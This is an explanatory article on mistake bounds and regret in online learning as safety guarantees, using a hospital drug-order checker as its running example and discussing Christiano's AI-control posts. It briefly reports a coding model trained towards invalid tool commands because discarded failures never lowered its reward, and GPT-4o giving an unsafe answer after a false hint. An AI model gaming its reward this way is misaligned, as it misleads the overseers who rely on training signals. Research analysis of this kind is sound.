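# Bounds on the total number of errors as a safety guarantee for learning systems

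## Learning during deployment and what can be promised about it

Developers train most machine learning systems on collected data, test them, and release them once learning has ended. Some systems keep learning while people use them, and these will make errors because they keep meeting things they have not yet learned. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data, can often provide an upper limit on the total number of these errors, but usually does not predict when they will occur. The value of such a limit as a safety guarantee depends on how much harm a single error can do and how bad its timing can be.

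### Rounds, answers and feedback

These limits come from the theory of online learning, where "online" means that the data arrive piece by piece and the learner must act on each piece before seeing the next. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes this process as a series of rounds. In round t, the learner receives an input xₜ and gives an output pₜ. It then receives the true answer yₜ and suffers a loss, which measures how far the output was from the true answer. For yes-or-no questions, with answers coded as 1 and 0, the usual loss is |pₜ − yₜ|. This is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the total loss is the number of errors. In the paper's example of forecasting rain, today's measurements are the input and tomorrow's weather is the true answer.

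The theory assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. They may follow a fixed pattern or arrive at random, or an opponent may choose them in reaction to the learner, as spammers do with a filter. Without any restriction, however, no limit on the total number of errors could be guaranteed, because an opponent could ask the same question in every round, wait for the answer, and declare the opposite correct. One way to exclude this is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of rules that the learner considers possible, and assume that one rule in the class produces all the true answers. A problem that meets this assumption is called realizable. The opponent may still choose the true rule and the order of the questions, but cannot contradict the rule afterwards.

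Many learners also believe some hypotheses more than others before seeing any data. A hypothesis's share of this initial belief is its prior weight.

### A checker for medication orders

For example, a hospital might use a checker program that either approves an order for a certain drug or holds it for a pharmacist. Ten warning signs can appear on an order, including kidney failure, pregnancy and a second drug that thins the blood. Each sign either matters for this drug or does not, and the checker should hold an order if it shows at least one sign that matters. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which signs matter, each giving a candidate rule, and exactly one rule is right. After every order, a pharmacist tells the checker the correct decision, whether the checker approved the order or held it.

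Each order is one round. The signs on it are the input, the decision to approve or hold is the output, and the pharmacist's finding is the feedback. The 1,024 rules form the hypothesis class, and the problem is realizable because the right rule is among them. If there is no reason to favour any rule, the checker gives each a prior weight of 1/1,024.

After each finding, the checker can eliminate every rule that would have decided that order wrongly. If it always follows the majority of the remaining rules (the halving algorithm), it will make at most ten errors, however many orders arrive. Harmful approvals and needless holds count equally as errors.

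### What a training phase leaves out

The hospital could instead follow the usual practice of training the checker on a year of past orders and then releasing it with its rule fixed. Suppose no order in that year was for a pregnant patient. The records may well settle which of the other nine signs are reasons to hold an order, but they fit both a rule that treats pregnancy as a reason to hold and a rule that ignores it. More records of the same kind would not show which rule is right. The two rules disagree only on orders where pregnancy is the one sign that could matter, and if training happened to pick the wrong rule, the fixed checker will decide every such order wrongly.

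Gaps of this sort are common in industrial use. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production after the models had learned the old ones, which stayed in operation. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines. Some of those baselines also updated on new data, so the figure compares ways of updating and does not measure the effect of stopping learning altogether.

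Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for learning during deployment in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. They argue that no finite training phase can capture the environment of most deployed systems, and they call the arrival of situations outside the training data "emergent novelty". They consider it inevitable whenever the world is more complex than the system can represent. The argument does not apply when the world is small enough, as they concede for a program that has completely solved checkers. Their evidence consists largely of successful deployments, such as Lyft's ride-matching system, so it shows that learning after release can be beneficial but not how often it goes wrong.

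Behdin and colleagues list three further sources of change: the system's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, and the people in charge revise their goals. The limit of ten errors still applies when the checker sees its first pregnant patient, because the case is new but the right rule is the same as before. The limit no longer applies if the hospital rewrites its guidelines, because the right rule changes and no single member of the class fits all the answers.

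Large language models mostly still follow the older pattern. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, and conversations with users don't change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a reason to prefer this: if every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

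Some developers have greatly shortened the cycle of retraining and release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests. Cursor does this to narrow the gap between training and use. A simulated training environment can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

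An ordinary safety evaluation describes a fixed model, so it goes out of date as the model keeps learning and its weights change. A bound on total errors applies to the learning procedure, so it can hold however much the model changes, provided the procedure keeps meeting the assumptions of the proof. This is easy to ensure for the checker, which never reinstates a rule it has eliminated, but much harder for neural networks, which tend to overwrite old knowledge as they acquire new knowledge.

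### Christiano's case for a limit on the total

The argument for treating such limits as a safety tool comes from *Handling adversarial errors*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, last edited in February 2016. At the time, Christiano used "AI control" to mean the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Since 2017 he has called this alignment.

He argues that even after an enormous effort, the training data will lack some features of the domain, so nobody can ever declare that the model has finished learning and will make no more errors. Yet in many settings one can prove that "the learner won't make too many mistakes in total". The learner may take a very long time to master the whole domain if parts of it do not appear, but ignorance of a feature does no damage until that feature appears. It may well cause an error then, and feedback on the error reduces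 the learner's ignorance.

In the hospital, a decade might pass without a pregnant patient. The checker will not have learned whether pregnancy matters, but this harms no one. The first relevant order may produce an error, and the pharmacist's finding then permanently settles whether pregnancy matters. The checker makes at most ten errors in total, whether all the signs appear in the first week or over thirty years. The bound does not specify when those errors will occur, so the checker may still make one after ten years without any.

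According to Christiano, the guarantee holds only if the learner receives feedback when it errs and continues to learn from that feedback. Without strong assumptions about the training data, he says, nothing can be guaranteed about a system that trains for a month and is then deployed with no further learning.

The guarantee weakens as feedback becomes sparser. If the learner receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, as it would if a pharmacist reviewed one order in a hundred, each counted mistake represents about a hundred bad decisions, and a limit of ten counted mistakes allows about a thousand. It also matters which decisions go unreviewed. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which their model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then pushed the model towards invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts never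 lowered its reward. Counting invalid commands as failures fixed the problem.

Christiano explains the limit using Bayesian reasoning, which shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predict best. Whenever the learner predicts worse than the true hypothesis would have, the true hypothesis gains belief. Its share of the total belief can never exceed 100%, so if it began with a reasonable prior weight, this can happen only a limited number of times. The argument fails if the true hypothesis began with no weight, because it can then never gain any.

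A promise about when errors occur would be much more useful than a bound on their total number, and Christiano considered two alternatives to settling for the bound. Researchers could abandon supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), but it works too well in practice for that to be attractive. Or they could try to understand it deeply enough to control which errors a learner makes and when, but he doubted that this was possible, since the statements one would want to prove might be false. He preferred to build systems that could tolerate a small number of errors, even at the worst moments. This moves the difficulty from the learner to the system around it, so the strength of the argument depends on the prospects for building such systems.

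### Batch and online guarantees

In a companion post, *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano takes the assumption that an AI "predicts well" to mean that it does about as well as the best member of some comparison class, such as all linear formulas or all strategies that a living human could carry out. He then distinguishes two versions of the assumption.

- Batch: after enough training sequences, the predictor's expected performance on a new sequence from the same distribution is almost as good as that of the best fixed predictor in the class.
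- Online: on any sequence whatever, the total quality of the predictions is close to the total quality of the best fixed predictor in the class.

The batch version matches the standard textbook model, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In that model, the learner receives all its examples first and predicts only after it has finished learning (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, chapter "Online Learning").

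Christiano considers the batch guarantee much weaker than the online one, and nearly impossible to use rigorously in practice, because the data a system meets after training normally come from a different distribution. In the hospital example, a batch guarantee might establish that the checker errs on very few orders from the present mix of patients, even if it gets every pregnant patient wrong, as long as there are hardly any pregnant patients. If the hospital then opens a maternity ward, the mix changes, and the guarantee does not limit errors on the new patients. The online limit of ten errors covers the whole sequence, before and after the ward opens.

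Christiano prefers the online version, but an online guarantee does not bound the probability of error on any particular order. A batch guarantee, where its assumption holds, gives a low probability of error on the next order. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in a 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), points out that a learner with a suitable online guarantee also yields a standard batch guarantee when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

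How strong an online guarantee can be depends on what the feedback reveals. The pharmacist's finding shows how all 1,024 rules would have performed, including those the checker did not follow. Christiano notes that in such cases the shortfall against the best member of the class typically grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. If a learner can judge an option only by trying it, the shortfall generally grows in proportion to the number of options. Cesa-Bianchi adds the case of selective feedback, as with a spam filter whose users comment only on the messages that reach them. A checker that received feedback only on the orders it approved would be in that position, and might never learn that some of its holds were needless.

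Christiano calls these models crude and accepts that an online guarantee does not describe an algorithm's performance very well, even when the algorithm was designed to satisfy it. He claims only that such a guarantee allows precise discussion without assumptions about the distribution of the data, and that it is almost as easy to attain as a batch guarantee.

### Five kinds of promise

A limit on the number of errors is only one of the guarantees that a hospital might ask for. The main candidates differ in what they limit:

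- Number of errors: the checker's wrong decisions never exceed a fixed total, whatever the order of the inputs.
- Regret: the checker's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule in a comparison class by no more than a stated amount, even if no rule in the class is always right.
- Cumulative loss: the sum of graded penalties over all rounds, for instance penalties for giving a low probability to what turned out to be true, stays below a limit.
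- Time of last mistake: after a certain round the checker never errs again.
- Chance of catastrophe: the probability that the checker ever causes harm which no later good performance can repair stays below a stated level.

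## Mistake bounds: a fixed limit on the number of errors

A mistake bound is a limit on a learner's total errors that holds for every sequence of inputs. Littlestone (1988) worked out the basic theory for yes-or-no questions in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. Take a learning algorithm A and a class C of rules. For each rule f in C, let M_A(f) be the largest number of errors that A makes on any sequence of inputs when f supplies the true answers. Let M_A(C) be the largest of these values over all rules in C. Any number at least that large is a mistake bound for A on C. The optimal mistake bound, opt(C), is the lowest M_A(C) that any algorithm achieves, however slow. Littlestone considers only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output after the same history.

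### The halving algorithm

The medication checker keeps a list of the rules that agree with every finding so far and follows the majority of them. Ties may go either way, and in the run below the checker breaks them by approving the order.

| Round | Signs on the order | Rules for holding | Rules for approving | Checker | Pharmacist's finding | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asthma, age over 75 | 768 | 256 | holds | approve | 256 |
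| 2 | asthma | 0 | 256 | approves | approve | 256 |
| 3 | second blood thinner | 128 | 128 | approves | hold | 128 |
| 4 | kidney failure, liver disease | 96 | 32 | holds | hold | 96 |
| 5 | liver disease | 64 | 32 | holds | approve | 32 |
| 6 | kidney failure | 32 | 0 | holds | hold | 32 |

The checker errs in rounds 1, 3 and 5. Round 4 shows that kidney failure or liver disease matters, and round 5 rules out liver disease. So by round 6 all the remaining rules agree that kidney failure matters, even though no order has had it as the only sign.

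Each time the checker errs, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong and are removed. The right rule always stays because it agrees with every finding. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 rules to only the right one, so the checker can make at most ten errors. For any finite class, the same argument gives a limit of log₂|C| errors, where |C| is the number of rules. The limit also tightens during the run. After round 6, the 32 remaining rules allow at most five more errors, so this checker will make at most eight in total.

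Littlestone points out that the proof still works if the algorithm updates its list only after errors. The pharmacist would then have to report only the wrong decisions, though somebody would still have to notice them.

Listing all the rules soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 possible signs give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. Littlestone's main contribution was Winnow, an algorithm that stores just one number per sign. Each sign starts with a weight of 1, and the checker holds an order if the weights of the signs on it add up to more than half the number of possible signs. After a needless hold, it sets the weights of those signs to zero, and after a wrong approval, it doubles them. If k of the n signs matter, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 errors. With three relevant signs among 1,000, that is 61 errors, compared with a limit of 1,000 for halving over the full list. Winnow can be run without knowing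 k in advance.

### The Littlestone dimension

The size of a class can be a poor guide to how many errors it allows. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 drug combinations is dangerous. There are again 1,024 rules, one for each candidate, so the formula gives a limit of ten errors. But a checker that follows the majority of the remaining rules will approve each new combination until it meets the dangerous one, and it will make no more errors after that because the first one identifies the correct rule.

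The Littlestone dimension gives the right answer in both cases. It is defined using trees in which every branching point has an input and one branch for each possible answer. The dimension is the number of levels in the deepest complete tree where, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the answers along that path. For the ten-sign checker, one such tree has ten levels, with an order showing only the first sign at the top, an order showing only the second sign at every branching point on the next level, and so on. This tree meets the condition because any sequence of ten answers fits one of the 1,024 rules.

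An adversary can use the tree to force errors. It presents the input at the top, waits for the learner's answer, declares the opposite answer correct and moves down the matching branch, then repeats this at each level. The adversary never contradicts itself, because each path through the tree is consistent with some rule. A deterministic learner therefore makes a mistake at every level, so its mistake bound cannot be below the Littlestone dimension.

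Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more errors than this number. For each new input, it splits the surviving rules into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, and gives the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole list, because joining their trees under the new input would then give a tree one level deeper than the maximum. Each error therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving list by at least one, so the total number of errors cannot exceed the dimension of the original list.

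The Littlestone dimension thus equals opt(C). Halving is optimal for the ten-sign checker, where its maximum number of errors and the Littlestone dimension are both ten. But Littlestone constructed a class of nine rules on eight inputs for which halving can make three errors and the optimal algorithm makes at most two.

### Thresholds: easy to sample, impossible to bound

Some very simple classes have no mistake bound. Suppose the checker has to learn the largest safe dose of a drug, a number a between 0 and 1, and should approve every dose up to a and hold every larger one. An adversary starts with an order for a dose of 1/2. If the checker holds it, the adversary declares it safe, and a must lie in the upper half. If the checker approves it, the adversary declares it unsafe, and a must lie in the lower half. The next order is for the midpoint of the remaining interval. Since an interval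 of real numbers can always be divided again, the adversary can force an error in every round, for any number of rounds.

The problem is easy when the doses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose the checker approves only doses no larger than the largest one already found to be safe. After m orders, it errs on the next one only if that dose is the largest safe dose among all m + 1. The chance of this is at most 1/(m + 1), or one in a thousand after 999 orders. The expected number of errors over a million orders is fewer than 15. There is still no fixed limit on the total, because the expected number can grow with the logarithm of the number of orders.

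The VC dimension governs learning from random samples. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because no threshold rule can approve a large dose and hold a smaller one. The Littlestone dimension is never lower than the VC dimension and can be arbitrarily larger. Littlestone showed this with 2ⁿ thresholds on whole numbers, where the VC dimension stays at 1 and the optimal mistake bound is n.

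Rounding therefore restores a finite limit. If doses come in whole milligrams from 1 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible thresholds, and a learner need make at most ten errors. Each doubling of the precision adds one more. Another option is to restrict the adversary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a result by Haghtalab and colleagues for adversaries that can choose only the distribution from which each input is drawn, and cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few points. A finite VC dimension is then enough for the average regret per round to approach zero, although the total regret may still grow without limit.

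### What the limit covers

A mistake bound, where one exists, holds for any inputs in any order. Because of this generality, as Littlestone acknowledges, nobody can say how early the errors will come. The count also doesn't reflect how severe each error is. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful.

The argument also depends on the right rule being in the class. Suppose kidney failure and a second blood thinner are each harmless with this drug but dangerous together. After two orders, each showing one of these signs, the checker has ruled out both signs as reasons to hold an order. When the pharmacist then holds an order that shows both, no rule is left on the list, and the limit of ten errors no longer holds. One mistaken finding by the pharmacist can do similar damage by permanently removing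 the right rule. Algorithms such as weighted majority cope better because they reduce a rule's vote after an error instead of removing it, but their guarantees concern regret.

### Reasoning in many steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning models may generate thousands of intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the model can make an error at any token, one might expect longer reasoning to contain more errors.

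Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that it need not. In their model, an unknown deterministic rule, the generator, produces M tokens one after another, and the last token is the answer. In each round the learner receives a prompt and predicts the answer, and only a wrong answer counts as an error. The learner then sees either the whole chain of tokens or just the answer. The generator belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension L.

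If the learner sees the whole chain, it makes at most L errors, however long the chain is. The proof adapts Littlestone's optimal algorithm. The learner keeps all the generators that fit the chains seen so far, and predicts the chain for which the generators that produce it have the highest Littlestone dimension. At most one possible chain can leave the dimension unchanged, so every wrong prediction lowers it by at least one. Doron-Arad and colleagues report that *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) independently proves the same result.

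If the learner sees only answers, the limit can grow with the length M of the reasoning, but at most logarithmically, on the order of L log(LM). For L = 10, the inequality in the proof gives a limit of 369 errors with chains of 1,000 steps and 582 with chains of a million steps, compared with ten for a learner that sees the steps.

Some classes do show this logarithmic growth. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct one in which nearly all the generators agree on any single step, so an error about one step would eliminate nearly all of them. Over M steps, the rare disagreements accumulate until the final answers divide the class into sizeable groups, so an error about the final answer eliminates only a fixed fraction of the generators. Other classes show no growth, and essentially every rate in between also occurs, even when L is 1.

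Seeing the steps does not always reduce the number of errors by much. For generators that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, the optimal bound is of order d² with either kind of feedback and for every length. Here the steps mainly save computation. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient learner that sees only the answers can keep its errors to a polynomial number, but one that also sees the steps can keep them to about d² log d.

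All these results are for deterministic generators. People usually run language models with some randomness, and then a learner that sees only answers can do far worse. Doron-Arad and colleagues give an example with two generators, one of which flips the last bit with probability 1/4 at each step and the other with probability 3/4. A learner that saw each step would soon tell them apart. But after three steps from the same start, the final bit is 1 with probability 44% under one generator and 56% under the other, and after five steps the probabilities are 48% and 52%. For chains of odd length M, the learner's regret can reach the order of 2^M, over about 4^M rounds. The pair is artificial, but it shows that the logarithmic limit does not hold for random generators in general.

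A parallel theory covers chains drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) show that with two possible tokens, the number of example chains a learner needs depends on the VC dimension but not on the chains' length. Their method trains several generators on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at each step. It works for thresholds on the line, where the online limit is infinite, but it provides only a batch guarantee, which is that a new chain from the same source is unlikely to contain an error.

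### Separate limits for two kinds of error

Balcan and colleagues study a learner that checks chains of reasoning. It identifies the first faulty step or declares the chain correct, and an expert then tells it the correct verdict. A mistake bound suits this task because the checker's verdicts influence what the model producing the reasoning writes next, so the inputs do not come from a fixed distribution. They count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately because a system may build on a faulty step it has accepted, but can usually try again after a needless rejection.

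A majority vote over a class of |H| checkers makes on the order of log |H| errors, counting both kinds. If the learner may never accept a faulty step, the number of errors can rise to |H| − 1. In the example of the single dangerous drug combination, a checker that must never approve that combination has to hold every new combination, and may do so needlessly 1,023 times. A checker that is allowed one wrong approval can approve everything until it makes that error, and then it makes no others.

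Under Balcan and colleagues' general formula, the limit on total errors falls quickly as the learner is allowed to accept more faulty steps. For any class of 1,024 checkers, a learner that may never accept a faulty step can keep its total errors to 1,023. The limit drops to 44 if it may accept one faulty step, and to 18 if it may accept two. If it may accept five, the limit is ten, the same as for a plain majority vote.

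With some classes of rules, a learner can avoid all harmful errors without raising its mistake bound, and the ten-sign checker uses such a class. For every surviving rule that leaves out a doubtful sign, the same rule with that sign added also survives, so at least half of the surviving rules would hold any order that shows a doubtful sign. If the checker holds orders when there is a tie, all of its errors, still at most ten, will be needless holds. If it approves them, as in the run above, an adversary can make all ten errors harmful approvals. How the checker breaks ties doesn't affect the mistake bound, but it can determine whether any patient is harmed, as long as the right rule is in the class.

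### Whether anyone can calculate the limit in advance

The hospital can work out its limit of ten before the first order arrives. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that the corresponding limit for a language model can be infeasible to calculate or even approximate.

Spelda and Stritecky consider a model that receives a restricted request, one to which its developer wants a safe response, and that can adapt only to the text in its prompt. Each token of the response counts as a round, and each token that departs from the safest response counts as an error. The possible safe responses correspond to the rules, and a table records which tokens each of them contains. The optimal mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. Spelda and Stritecky cite a 2017 result by Manurangsi and Rubinstein that,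 under a common assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time, even with the full table. They conclude that the number of alignment errors can be unpredictable. Attackers face the same obstacle, which Spelda and Stritecky think favours defenders as long as the developer has acted responsibly and the safe responses stay secret.

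The complexity result is much narrower than this conclusion. It rules out a fast method that works for every possible table, but the dimension is easy to estimate for many particular classes, including the ten-sign checker and the thresholds. Spelda and Stritecky describe how to construct a hard set of safe responses, but do not show that any actual model's safe responses form such a set. The result also concerns close estimates of the dimension, and a safety guarantee needs only an upper limit. The logarithm of the number of safe responses is always such a limit for an optimal learner, and anyone with the table can count the responses.

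Even if we knew the exact dimension, we would learn little about how many errors a real model will make. The dimension is the lowest limit that any algorithm can achieve, and a language model may well make more errors than the best algorithm. The optimal algorithm in the paper also learns after each token whether it was correct. A deployed model receives no such feedback while it writes, and without feedback no mistake bound applies. The paper also assumes that the safest response is among those the model has learned, because its developer trained it to respond safely. If safety training missed a kind of request, the assumption fails for those requests, which are also the ones where an error is most likely.

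Another problem is how Spelda and Stritecky calculate their numbers. They take a safe sentence of 13 tokens and set the mistake bound at 13, which treats the length of one path as the depth of a complete tree. A complete tree with 13 levels needs at least 2¹³ = 8,192 different responses, one for each path, and a class containing a single response has a Littlestone dimension of zero. If the length of the response gave the dimension, anyone could find it by counting tokens, and it would not be hard to approximate.

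Their empirical support consists of a few prompts about one question, what follows from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension. GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer in its own words. When the researchers attached the paper containing their preferred sentence, GPT-4o began its answer with that sentence, and three other models did much the same. This shows that models can repeat a sentence from an attached document, but it hardly tests a claim about computational complexity. In a last trial, the researchers put a false hint into the question, which did not require estimating a Littlestone dimension, and GPT-4o gave an answer that they classed as unsafe.

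## Regret: errors counted against the best available rule

A mistake bound requires a rule that is never wrong, and many problems have no such rule. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) mention that the right rule may be outside the class, the answers may be recorded wrongly, or the inputs may omit something relevant. For example, if the right decision about an order depends on the patient's weight and the order does not show it, two identical orders can require opposite decisions, and every rule will be wrong about one of them.

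The halving algorithm then fails, and no other algorithm can restore a fixed limit on errors, because any checker would be wrong about half the time if the findings were coin tosses. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, has the more modest aim that the learner should make few errors if at least one rule makes few, though it may make many if every rule does.

Regret measures how far the learner falls short of this aim. After T rounds,

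regret = M − m,

where M is the number of errors the learner has made and m is the number made by the best fixed rule in the comparison class. The best rule is the one with the fewest errors over those T rounds, so nobody knows which it is until the end. If some rule is always right, m is zero and a limit on regret is simply a mistake bound.

### Weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm gives every rule a weight of 1. In each round, the checker adds up the weights of the rules that would hold the order and, separately, of those that would approve it, and follows the larger total. After the pharmacist's finding, the checker halves the weight of every rule that was wrong, but never removes a rule.

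Charikar's proof compares two limits on the total weight W of all N rules. W starts at N. Whenever the checker errs, the rules that were wrong hold at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of it. After M errors, W is therefore at most N(3/4)^M. But the best rule has been wrong only m times and still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and W cannot be smaller than that. So

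(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

With 1,024 rules, log₂ N is 10. If one rule is always right, the limit is 24 errors, compared with 10 for halving. If the best rule errs 100 times, the limit is 265, while halving would have no limit.

The factor of 2.41 is a serious weakness when even the best rule is often wrong. If that rule errs on 20% of a million orders, the checker may err on 48% of them, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Milder penalties bring the factor closer to 2, but Littlestone and Warmuth prove that no deterministic learner can get below 2. If two rules disagree about an order, an adversary can send that order 2m + 1 times and declare the checker wrong every time. One of the two rules is right most of the time, so it errs at most m times, while the checker errs 2m + 1 times.

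### Choosing at random

The adversary in this argument knows what the checker will decide. The randomized version of the algorithm prevents this by following one rule in each round, picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. The adversary may know all the weights but not which rule the checker will pick. When the wrong rules hold slightly more than half of the weight, the deterministic checker always errs, but the randomized one errs only about half the time.

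Let each error now multiply a rule's weight by some number β between 0 and 1. If the wrong rules hold a fraction F of the weight in some round, the chance of an error is F, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1−β)F). The sum of F over all rounds is the expected number of errors, E. The final weight is therefore at most N e^(−(1−β)E), and it is at least β^m because of the best rule. Solving for E gives

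E ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

With β = 1/2, the bound is 1.39m + 2 ln N, and with β = 3/4 it is 1.15m + 4 ln N. A milder penalty brings the checker closer to the best rule in the long run but makes it slower to learn which rules are good.

The best compromise depends on the number of rounds. Writing β as e^(−η), where η is called the learning rate, a theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi limits the expected regret to (ln N)/η + Tη/8. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it with the best choice, η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

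regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For a million orders and 1,024 rules, η is about 0.0074, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 0.7%. The limit on regret is about 1,860 errors more than the best rule makes, compared with a limit of ten errors in total in the realizable case.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) proves that no algorithm can improve the leading constant in this formula when T and N are large. Suppose the T answers are coin tosses and N rules guess at random. Every learner will err about half the time, but the luckiest of the N rules will make about √((T/2) ln N) fewer errors.

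The limit is much lower if the best rule makes few errors and the learner knows roughly how many to expect. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret is then at most √(m ln N) + (log₂ N)/2. For 1,024 rules, the limits on total errors are:

| Errors of the best rule | Deterministic weighted majority | Randomized algorithm, expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 265 | 131 |
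| 10,000 | 24,118 | 10,268 |
| 200,000 | 481,908 | 201,182 |

If the learner doesn't know m, it can start with a low guess and raise it when necessary, which increases the regret by only a small constant factor. The figures in the last column are expectations, so an unlucky run can exceed them.

### A vanishing average and a growing total

A regret of 1,860 is 0.19% of a million orders. Over a hundred million orders, the bound is about 18,600, or 0.019%. The average regret per order approaches zero as the number of orders grows, and researchers call a learner with this property "no-regret". But the total increases tenfold each time the number of orders increases a hundredfold, and it has no upper limit. (Subconstant regret, where the total shrinks to zero, is a much stronger property.) Regret also excludes the best rule's own errors. If that rule is wrong about 1% of orders, it makes a million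 errors in a hundred million orders, and a regret bound does not limit these.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, give an example of errors that become rarer but never stop. A generator has to produce valid items from blocks of increasing size, each containing at most one invalid item. If the number of items is given in advance, the generator can pick a block large enough to supply them all without repeats, and so make at most one error. If it has to continue indefinitely, it will eventually use up every block, and each new block may bring another error. The error rate can still fall to zero because the blocks keep getting larger. Li and colleagues prove that no generator can guarantee that its errors will eventually stop on this problem.

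Total regret can stay below a fixed number when the data are random rather than chosen by an adversary. According to *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018), a learner that sees how every option performed can achieve this by following whichever option has the best average so far. But the limit applies only to regret, and the best option may itself keep failing at a constant rate.

### What the comparison class leaves out

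Low regret is reassuring only if some rule in the comparison class performs well. Suppose again that kidney failure and a second blood thinner are dangerous only together, which none of the 1,024 rules can express. If a third of orders show only kidney failure, a third show only a second blood thinner, and a third show both, every rule errs on at least a third of the orders. The rule that ignores both signs errs on exactly a third, so a checker that follows it has zero regret even though it approves every dangerous order.

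The hospital could add each of the 45 possible pairs of signs to the list as a new sign. This gives 55 signs and at most 2⁵⁵ rules. The limit on regret for a million orders rises from about 1,860 to about 4,370, but the best rule's errors fall from about 333,000 to none. Because the limit depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, enlarging a doubtful class usually adds few errors. However, a checker that lists every rule would now have to store up to 36 quadrillion weights.

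The standard definition also compares the learner with a fixed rule, which makes little sense if the hospital revises its guidelines. Littlestone and Warmuth use a variant that stops reducing a rule's weight once the weight is very small, so a rule that was wrong under the old guidelines can quickly regain influence. If the checker halves weights but leaves any below a tenth of the average unchanged, it makes at most 44 errors under each version of the guidelines by their formula, provided some rule is always right while that version lasts. The total then depends on how often the guidelines change.

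Regret also scores every rule on the orders that actually arrived. If doctors respond to frequent holds by no longer prescribing the drug to frail patients, a more lenient rule would have received different orders, and regret does not account for them. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano notes a similar ambiguity within a single round, where the learner's action may influence the feedback that people give on all the possible actions. One can guarantee good performance either with the feedback held fixed or with the action's effect on it included. He thinks the first guarantee is typically easier to obtain and probably more useful for controlling AI. He also warns that an ordinary comparison class is probably not enough, because a learner can offset failures on important predictions by doing unusually well on trivial ones, and still match the class in total.

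### What the learner sees afterwards

Christiano calls regret "small" if it is logarithmic in the size of the class and "large" if it is linear. Which applies depends on whether the learner can evaluate a rule without using it (off-policy learning), as the checker can.

The number of errors a learner makes can depend on the feedback it gets. A learner guessing a four-digit passcode, which has 10,000 possible values, makes one error if it sees the correct code after its first wrong guess, but may make 9,999 if it is told only that each guess was wrong. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, attribute to Long the general result that, with k possible answers, a class that allows one error under full feedback can allow k − 1 when the feedback is only "right" or "wrong".

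When no option is always right, regret grows more slowly with the number of options if the learner sees the result of every option rather than only the one it chose. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of N options in each round and sees only the result of that choice. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) gives the best achievable regret over T rounds as on the order of √(NT), compared with √(T log N) when the learner sees every result. A hospital that chose among 1,024 treatment plans and saw only how the chosen plan worked would have regret on the order of 32,000 over a million patients.

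This grows with the square root of N, which is consistent with Christiano's "linear". *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (2014) points out that regret higher by a factor of √N means N times as many rounds to reach the same average performance, so the time needed to find a good option is linear in N. Some problems fall between the two extremes because trying one option also reveals the results of some others, as with treatment plans that differ only in dose.

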